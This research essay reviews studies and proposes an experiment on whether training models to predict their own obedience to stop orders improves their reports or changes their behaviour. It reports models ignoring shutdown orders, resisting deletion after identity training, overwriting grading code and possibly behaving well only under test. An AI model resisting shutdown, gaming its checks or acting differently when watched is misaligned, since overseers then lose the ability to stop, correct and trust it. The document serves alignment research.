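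Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from hundreds of billions of words of general text. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

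| Text about AI in training | Reward hacking, largest model (Hu and colleagues) | Reward hacking, Haiku (Hu and colleagues) | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios (Tice and colleagues) | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios (Tice and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 4.7% | 4.1% | 45% | 40% |
| Added: AI behaves badly | 9.1% | 7.2% | 51% | 40% |
| Added: AI behaves well | 3.5% | 2.9% | 9% | 6% |
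| Most removed | not tested | not tested | 31% | 22% |

In both studies, opposite descriptions moved the behaviour they described in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues also made sure that their two sets of documents mentioned reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so the difference in their effects probably comes from what the documents claim. However, the documents about cheating did not increase cheating in one of the middle-sized models, and the documents about honesty did not reduce it in the smallest.

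The documents about honesty also unintentionally raised the share of the largest model's responses whose private reasoning aimed at a high reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. This happened because some of the documents argued that serving the user is the best way to earn reward. A developer who wrote thousands of pages explaining why a model never resists shutdown could likewise make the model think about resistance more often.

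The large drop from 45% to 9% is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because choosing between two described actions is closer to reporting than to acting. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, and their models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools. A model could learn from the documents that AI assistants accept shutdown, choose that option every time, and still keep working when it was actually ordered to shut down. Hu and colleagues measured what models did when given a task, and found effects of a few percentage points.

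Neither study shows how such text affects deference. Avoiding shutdown is one of the temptations in Tice and colleagues' scenarios, but their main results pool it with deception, power seeking and the other temptations.

Later training weakened the effects without always removing them. After light training on answer format, Hu and colleagues' cheating-documents model tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained without the documents. That difference disappeared after more realistic training as a helpful assistant, but smaller differences in flattery and milder cheating sometimes survived. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time after further training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary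 text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up choosing better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

### Changes that do not come from what the text says

A model's deference can also shift for reasons other than the meaning of its training text. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but change behaviour in some unrelated way. The search produced 6,575 sets, each with about 150 prompts and responses, for eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers tried to identify which behaviour each of a selection of these sets would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

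The search kept only the sets that worked, so they are not a random sample, but they show that 150 innocuous examples can be enough. If a model obeyed fewer stop orders after learning to predict itself, the content of its predictions might not be the cause. Hu and colleagues could trace a change to the claims in the text because they used two sets of similar text that made opposite claims.

### Training again and again on a model's own outputs

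If a description slightly strengthens a behaviour, repeating the training could do more damage, because the stronger behaviour would feed into the next round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the general worry that a tendency grows when a model learns from its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

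Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about human nature and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". None concerned shutdown or correction. They fine-tuned a model on examples of the trait, had it write new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated this for several cycles. Each cycle used a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first fine-tuned model's score.

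The traits mostly faded or held steady. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of replies to users, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials, and small changes usually removed this growth. The lucky trait grew when the starting set had 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When a lucky case was rerun ten times from the same starting model with new random choices, the growth never recurred. For flattery, it recurred in five of ten reruns. More data kept a trait stable for as many as 20 cycles but did not strengthen it. Models whose traits grew tended to deteriorate in other ways, and one ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

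Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one answer in a pair more probable and the other less, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued each cycle from the latest weights. Traits then grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the text stayed fairly coherent. When they restarted each cycle from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. They suggest that imitation loses a little of the trait with each copy, while repeated preference training keeps pushing the same model further from where it began.

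The reassuring half of this result applies to self-prediction training when a developer repeatedly measures a model and fine-tunes it on the new record, a loop studied as performative prediction. The invented example with a weak coupling between report and behaviour settled down in the same way. But Roe and colleagues' models learned from samples of their own conduct, whereas a self-predicting model learns from statements about its conduct. A trait could grow through self-prediction training only if the statements changed the conduct and the changed conduct then altered the next round's statements. Roe and colleagues' supervised runs also restarted from the original model by default, so a developer who kept fine-tuning the same weights would be doing something closer to the preference experiment.

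Using reinforcement learning to reward agreement is closer still, because it favours some of a model's own outputs over others and continues from the latest weights. However, Self-CTRL does not train the model against the original model's answers, so it lacks the constant push away from the starting point that probably drove the growth. A developer running many rounds of it could still use Roe and colleagues' remedy of starting each round from the original weights.

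### What carries over to short first-person answers

The studies of documents used far more text than self-prediction training does. Hu and colleagues saw most of their change within the first 59 million tokens (words or parts of words). If each answer in a set of 30,000 self-prediction examples is five tokens long, the answers total 150,000 tokens, about 400 times fewer. The documents also say much more than an answer such as "Yes, I would stop", which gives no reason. Those that Tice and colleagues wrote explain why the AI system turned down the alternative, and stories about kindly AI characters in unrelated settings worked much less well.

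Other differences could give short answers a larger effect. They are in the first person and respond to questions about "you", so they may affect the model's idea of itself more directly than an article about AI systems does. No experiment here compares the two. Self-prediction training would also probably come last, with no later training to dilute it. Measured before any such later training, Tice and colleagues' documents had their largest effect when they were added near the end.

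Suppose, then, that short statements do have some effect of this kind. For the model that obeys routine stop orders every time and destructive ones 60% of the time, 40 of every 100 answers in an accurate record of the destructive orders amount to "I would not stop". If the model learned only that it disobeys this kind of order at this rate, the training would tend to keep its behaviour the same. But it might learn more broadly that it is an assistant that sometimes ignores people, and begin to disobey routine orders too. The evidence on such spillover is mixed. Hu and colleagues' documents about cheating also made models more deceptive and more flattering on political questions, but Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on the held-back scenarios.

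A developer could avoid this risk by training the model to say that it always stops, although it doesn't. Both document studies suggest that favourable descriptions can improve conduct, which would make the false statement somewhat truer. But in the nearest test with self-reports, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations that described Llama, and Qwen's behaviour did not move toward Llama's, though a penalty was holding it in place. If the model's behaviour did not change to match its statement, the developer would have taught it to give a false assurance about the orders that matter most.

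## Experiments that could tell the outcomes apart

One protocol could combine parts of the studies described so far into a test for deference. Researchers would measure how often a model obeys stop orders in many situations, train copies of it in different ways, and measure reports and behaviour again. Finally, they would change only the behaviour and check whether the reports change to match.

### Measuring deference before training

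The starting model has to disobey fairly often, or there will be little to predict and little room for obedience to rise. Its weights must be public so that researchers can train it and examine its internals. Qwen 3.8 27B, which ignored more than a quarter of the emergency orders on Terminal-Bench 2, meets both conditions. The protocol should keep the signature check, because without it a model that continues working may be doing so because it doubts the order is genuine.

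The situations can come from the method of Biyani and colleagues, who insert stop orders into recordings. The recordings need not come from the model under test, so every model and every trained copy can face identical orders. Six kinds of order, three sources of recordings and three stages of a task (early, middle and late) make 54 situations. Biyani and colleagues ran 9,000 trials per model, or about 167 per situation. Holding out two of the six kinds of order would leave 36 situations for training and 18 for testing. The other six models' rates on the same orders would serve as the cross-model predictor.

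Some of the measured differences between situations will be noise. Suppose the model's true rate of obedience averages 60% and varies between situations with a standard deviation of 15 points. If researchers ran each situation ten times, about half of the variation in the measured rates would be chance. With 50 runs, it would be about a sixth. Blandfort and Pawar discard a model's results on an evaluation when chance accounts for more than half of the variation. They also fixed their main claims before scoring the test data, and three results did not come out as specified, which is a good reason to copy the practice.

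For each situation, researchers would then ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many of 100 such orders it would obey. They would also ask the generic-subject question.

### The arms

Each arm starts from the same model and trains on the same amount of text. The table gives the answer each arm would teach for a destructive order that the model obeys 60% of the time.

| Arm | Trained answer | Penalty for changing behaviour |
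|---|---|---|
| True labels | 60 in 100 | None |
| True labels, behaviour held in place | 60 in 100 | KL penalty on stop orders |
| High false labels | 80 in 100 | None |
| Low false labels | 40 in 100 | None |
| Unrelated training | A number about something else | None |
| Reward for agreement | None fixed | None |

The false-label arms have no penalty because a penalty may have hidden a self-fulfilling shift when Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Llama's explanations. These arms can only use situations with true rates between 20% and 80%, because every label is shifted by 20 points and must stay between 0% and 100%.

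The experiment should give false labels to only two of the four kinds of order used in training and keep the true labels for the other two. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) used this type of comparison to separate a specific change from a general one. It trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what the model's "I" refers to, such as its weights or the process currently running, without stating any preferences or intentions. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and models trained to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. Rejections of proposals to end anything else fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training had not made the models more self-protective in general.

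Hao and Ho's models only chose between labelled options in imagined scenarios, so the result concerns what models say they would accept. Even so, 1,200 short statements about identity were enough to change how models respond to the prospect of being ended, which is a reason to keep such statements out of self-prediction answers. In the protocol, a self-fulfilling shift should appear mainly in the kinds of order that got false labels. If obedience changes equally for every kind, the cause is more likely something broader, although a model could also generalise from a few false labels to all stop orders.

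The unrelated training should closely resemble the self-prediction training, with questions on topics such as rainfall or late buses and answers out of 100. It measures the drift that any fine-tuning of this size would cause. A second version should use false answers, because training on false answers can itself do damage. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong. Training on the same number of correct answers served as the control.

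In the reward arm, the model states in one conversation how likely it is to obey a stop order and receives the order in another. The reward rises with the match between the stated probability and the model's behaviour. That behaviour should be measured as a rate over several runs, because scoring single acts rewards the model for being predictable. Pres and colleagues compared their method with rewarding responses alone and rewarding rules alone, so the equivalent here is to reward obedience alone in one training run and plausible reports alone in another. If obedience rises just as much when the reward does not depend on the report, then rewarding agreement between report and behaviour was not the cause. A model can also earn the reward by stopping whenever any text tells it to and reporting that it would, so the tests should include unauthorised stop orders.

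### Why false labels must run in both directions

Suppose that any fine-tuning makes this model 8 percentage points more obedient, perhaps by moving its behaviour toward that of a typical assistant. If researchers trained it only on the 80% labels, obedience would rise from 60% to 68%, toward the trained prediction, and they could easily mistake this for a self-fulfilling shift. But training on the 40% labels would also raise obedience to 68%, away from the prediction.

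The table adds a case where training moves behaviour a fifth of the way toward its label, and a case where both things happen.

| Arm | General drift only | Self-fulfilling shift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High labels (80%) | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| True labels (60%) | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| Low labels (40%) | 68% | 56% | 64% |

The self-fulfilling part is obedience in the high arm minus obedience in the low arm, divided by the 40 points between their labels. It is 0 in the first column and 0.2 in the other two. The general drift is the average of the two arms minus the original 60%, which gives 8, 0 and 8 points. A study with only low labels would miss the pull toward 40% in the last column, because obedience there rises from 60% to 64%.

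This calculation assumes that high and low labels shift obedience equally and have the same side effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption. In their experiments, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, measured by the probability it gave those answers relative to the correct ones. So the model's beliefs matter, whether or not they are true. A model that reports 95% obedience might find the true label of 60% hard to believe, a label of 80% easier and a label of 40% hardest. Low labels could then reduce obedience by making the model behave worse in general, which would look exactly like a self-fulfilling shift.

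Researchers could check for this by asking every arm the unrelated questions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used to detect misalignment, and by comparing the arms on the kinds of order that kept true labels. If the low arm does worse on both, its lower obedience on the falsely labelled orders is only weak evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Presenting the false record differently could also reduce the problem. The same researchers taught the model 12 false versions of recent events in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, while the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 versions. A false record written as detailed test logs might therefore do less damage than a bare number. Researchers could not rely on filtering the text to catch the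 problem in advance, because a standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of either dataset.

### What each outcome predicts

The table compares the three outcomes with two ways a model can falsely appear to know itself. "Advantage" is how much better the model's self-reports predict its behaviour than the cross-model predictor or the model's answers to the generic-subject question do.

| Outcome | Re-measured behaviour | Resolution on held-out situations | Advantage over cross-model predictor and generic-subject question | Reports after the last step |
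|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reports | About the same in every arm | Rises | Positive and growing | Follow the new behaviour |
| Changed behaviour (self-fulfilling) | Up with high labels, down with low labels | Can rise, if behaviour moves toward the reports there too | Can go either way | Stay near the trained figures |
| Uninformative reports | About the same in every arm | Near zero | None | Stay at the old average |
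| Reports about the typical assistant | The same, or more typical | Positive | None | Stay the same |
| Memorised rule | About the same in every arm | Positive where the rule fits | Positive where the rule fits | Stay the same |

No single column can tell all the outcomes apart. Re-measuring behaviour identifies a self-fulfilling shift but doesn't distinguish the other outcomes. Resolution exposes a model that always gives the same report, but not one that describes the typical assistant. Comparison with outside predictors exposes the latter, but a model that has memorised a rule about its own behaviour can still outperform them.

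Chance inflates resolution when researchers estimate it from few runs. If a model obeyed every order 60% of the time and researchers ran each group of orders only ten times, the measured rates would differ by chance and the resolution would be about 0.024 instead of zero. That is more than half the 0.04 resolution of fully accurate reports in the earlier example of routine and destructive orders. Boeken and colleagues use a correction for measured rates that, when applied to each group, removes this error on average.

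Researchers should also subtract any improvement in the cross-model predictor, as in Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments, in case training has only made the behaviour more typical.

The false-label arms can also provide evidence of better reports. A model might be trained on labels that put its deference rate at 80% but still defer 60% of the time. If it then reports 65%, its reports draw on something besides the labels, whereas a report of 80% would mean it has learned the labels.

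### Changing only the behaviour

In the last step, researchers fine-tune every copy on examples of how to respond to stop orders, without including any questions about the model itself. The new behaviour should not be predictable from the labels or from how a typical assistant behaves. For instance, the training could raise obedience to destructive orders from 60% to 90% and lower obedience to routine ones from 100% to 70%.

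The average is 80% before and after, so comparing averages would reveal nothing. Three models that had learned different things from the earlier training would now give different reports:

| What the reports rest on | Reports (routine, destructive) | Average report | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's current behaviour | 70%, 90% | 80% | 0.15 |
| The overall average | 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
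| Memorised figures | 100%, 60% | 80% | 0.24 |

The Brier score hardly separates a model whose predictions follow its behaviour from one that always predicts its average rate, so researchers should compare predictions with behaviour for each kind of order. Training on examples of stopping might also make the word "stop" more likely everywhere, including in reports. Moving the two rates in opposite directions guards against this explanation, because a general increase could not raise one report and lower the other.

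Changing the behaviour after the self-prediction training tests the reports harder than the nonsense-question experiment of Guo and colleagues, which taught the new behaviour and the explanations at the same time. It is closer to the test by Binder and colleagues, who changed GPT-4o's answers after it had learned to predict itself. It also matches the case where a developer updates a model after self-prediction training. A second model that learned to predict the first from the original record should take the same test. There is no reason to expect its predictions to follow the new behaviour, and if they did, the new behaviour could be guessed from outside the first model.

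Numbers would not capture some changes, such as a model now arguing before it stops. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* offers a way to score a written report. GPT-5.6 Luna reads a model's responses from before and after fine-tuning and writes a first-person account of 200 to 300 words about what changed. It is told to focus on recurring tendencies, treat an isolated example as an exception and mention what stayed the same. Researchers could ask the trained model how its handling of stop orders has changed and compare its answer with such an account.

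### How many runs it takes

A test at 5% significance reports a difference that isn't there one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that it finds a real difference of the stated size four times in five. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ on these terms, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², computed before rounding.

| Question | Runs per arm |
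|---|---|
| Did obedience move from 60% to 70%? | About 350 |
| Do the high and low arms differ, at 72% and 64%? | About 530 |
| Did obedience stay within 5 points of 60%? | About 2,020 |
| Is disobedience 0.3% or 1%? | About 2,060 |

The third question matters for claims of better reports because those claims assume that behaviour did not change. A small test misses most changes, so failing to find one is not enough to support that assumption. The figure uses Blandfort and Pawar's strict rule for claims of equivalence, which requires the whole 95% confidence interval to fall inside the margin.

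The full protocol would be hard to run on a very obedient model such as GPT-5.6-Sol. Even with 2,060 runs per arm, researchers would be comparing about 6 failures with about 21. They also couldn't give the model false labels 20 points above its true rate, because that rate is already 99.7%. The protocol therefore needs a model that disobeys more often, and the results might not carry over to the models that operators most want to trust.

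The formula also treats every run as independent, but a recording that leads a model to ignore one order may lead it to ignore the next. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they compute their intervals. Without a signature check, Fable 5 disobeyed 23.0% of 300 orders, six in each of 50 tasks, with an interval of 17.3% to 29.3%. Treating the runs as independent would give 18.2% to 27.8%, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. If orders in the same task were equally alike with 60 orders per task, as in the main experiment, 3,000 runs would be equivalent to only about 380. The size of the problem depends on the model, since the two intervals are almost identical for Qwen without the check. Adding tasks is safer than adding orders to the same tasks.

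Two copies trained on the same data can turn out differently, as they did in the repeated flattery runs of Roe and colleagues, and testing each copy on more orders cannot remove that variation. If obedience varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a guess, detecting a 10-point difference would take about six training runs per arm, even with 350 orders for each trained copy. Showing that obedience stayed within 5 points would take nearly 30.

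With both versions of the unrelated training, the protocol has seven arms. At six training runs per arm and 350 orders per copy, it needs 14,700 trials for each kind of order before the last step. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 trials in their main experiment, so this number is feasible. The 42 training runs, which are all repeated in the last step, would probably cost more than the trials.

### What the design can miss

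A model that recognises the tests could pass every part of the protocol and still behave differently in real work. Blandfort and Pawar list the ways a self-prediction experiment can fail, with a control for each, and mark only this one as not covered. The problem would affect every arm, so comparing arms could not reveal it. Researchers could compare stop orders in recordings of real developer sessions with stop orders in benchmark tasks, which are easier to recognise as tests. If training improves the reports only for the benchmark tasks, the model may have learned only how it behaves under test.

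Reports and behaviour depend on the same weights, so no arm changes only one of them. The KL penalty limits one side effect, but it also suppresses the self-fulfilling shift that the false labels are meant to detect, so arms with and without the penalty test different things. Even the last step alters the weights that produce reports. Moving obedience in opposite directions rules out the crudest spillover, but a subtler one could still shift the reports along with behaviour without the model working out anything about itself.

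Training can also produce a mixture of these outcomes. Suppose it lowers the model's reported rate of obeying destructive orders from 95% to 75% and raises the actual rate from 60% to 75%. Better reporting would have closed 20 points of the original 35-point gap and changed behaviour the other 15. Averages can hide opposite changes in behaviour, as they would if obedience rose by ten points in half the situations and fell by ten in the other half. Detecting ten-point changes in each of the 54 situations would take 350 runs per situation, or 18,900 per trained copy, so researchers would probably have to group the situations into a few broad categories.

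The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model's reports copy a learned rule. A model trained on its record might learn the sentence "I stop for cancellations but often ignore emergencies" and apply it to any new order that mentions either. Its reports would have resolution on many held-out situations and predict its behaviour better than other models' rates would. The last step should detect this, because the rule stays the same when behaviour changes. But the examples in that step might teach the model a new rule, as documents about AI behaviour can teach a model facts that it later acts on. Its reports would then follow its behaviour, but only by copying the new rule. An operator might not mind, as long as each later change in behaviour came from training that taught the rule as clearly.

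Blandfort and Pawar suggest tests that could help here, but they have not run them. One gives the model all the test cases for a condition together and asks for the overall rate, then asks about each case separately and averages the answers. If the model can simulate its response to a single case but cannot combine the results, the averaged answers should be more accurate. Another has the model write out its response to a case before predicting. If predictions improve, the model could already simulate itself but did not do so unprompted. A model that relies on a memorised rule would presumably gain little from either method.

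### What activation readers and patching add

With open weights, researchers can use probes, small predictors trained on a model's activations, to look for information missing from the model's reports. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* trained probes on the activations from the input alone, and they predicted many features of the output. An early-warning system built on these probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) by 91%. The method also sets provable bounds on the probes' error.

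Researchers could train a probe to predict from the activations at the end of a stop order whether the model will obey. If the probe does well on held-out orders while the model's reports do badly, the model has the information but doesn't use it in its reports. If the probe does no better than the cross-model predictor, the model might not have the information to report. Blandfort and Pawar propose a related probe that predicts a model's general rates from its activations as it answers, to test whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't put it into words. They expect that the model lacks it.

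Patching could test whether reports and behaviour depend on the same activations. Researchers would repeat the hint experiment of Guo and colleagues with two stop orders of the same kind, one that the model obeys and one that it ignores. If the model has memorised a rule, the effects of patching on reports and on behaviour should be only weakly linked, so patching might expose the rule without the last step. However, stop orders arrive late in long transcripts, so a suitable pair would be harder to find than two exam questions with the same hint.

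Neither method can distinguish better reports from changed behaviour. Suppose training on "I always stop" causes a model to stop, because whatever produces the sentence now also produces the action. Patching would show that reports and behaviour are tightly linked, just as it would in a model that had learned to consult its own dispositions. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by comparing behaviour before and after training.

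Claims about what a model believes are even less secure. After training on false answers, the models of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues still gave correct answers a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. But a probe trained to recognise true statements became worse at separating the truth from the trained falsehoods as the training answers became more wrong. Similarly, if a copy trained on the 80% labels reports 80%, one measure could suggest that it still believes 60% and another that it does not.

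*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to calibrate such instruments on a model with a known belief about its own obedience. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, so a model trained to lie may have learned only a reflex. Likewise, a model trained to say that it obeys 60% of stop orders may not believe it, and nobody has an independent way to confirm the belief that a probe is supposed to find.
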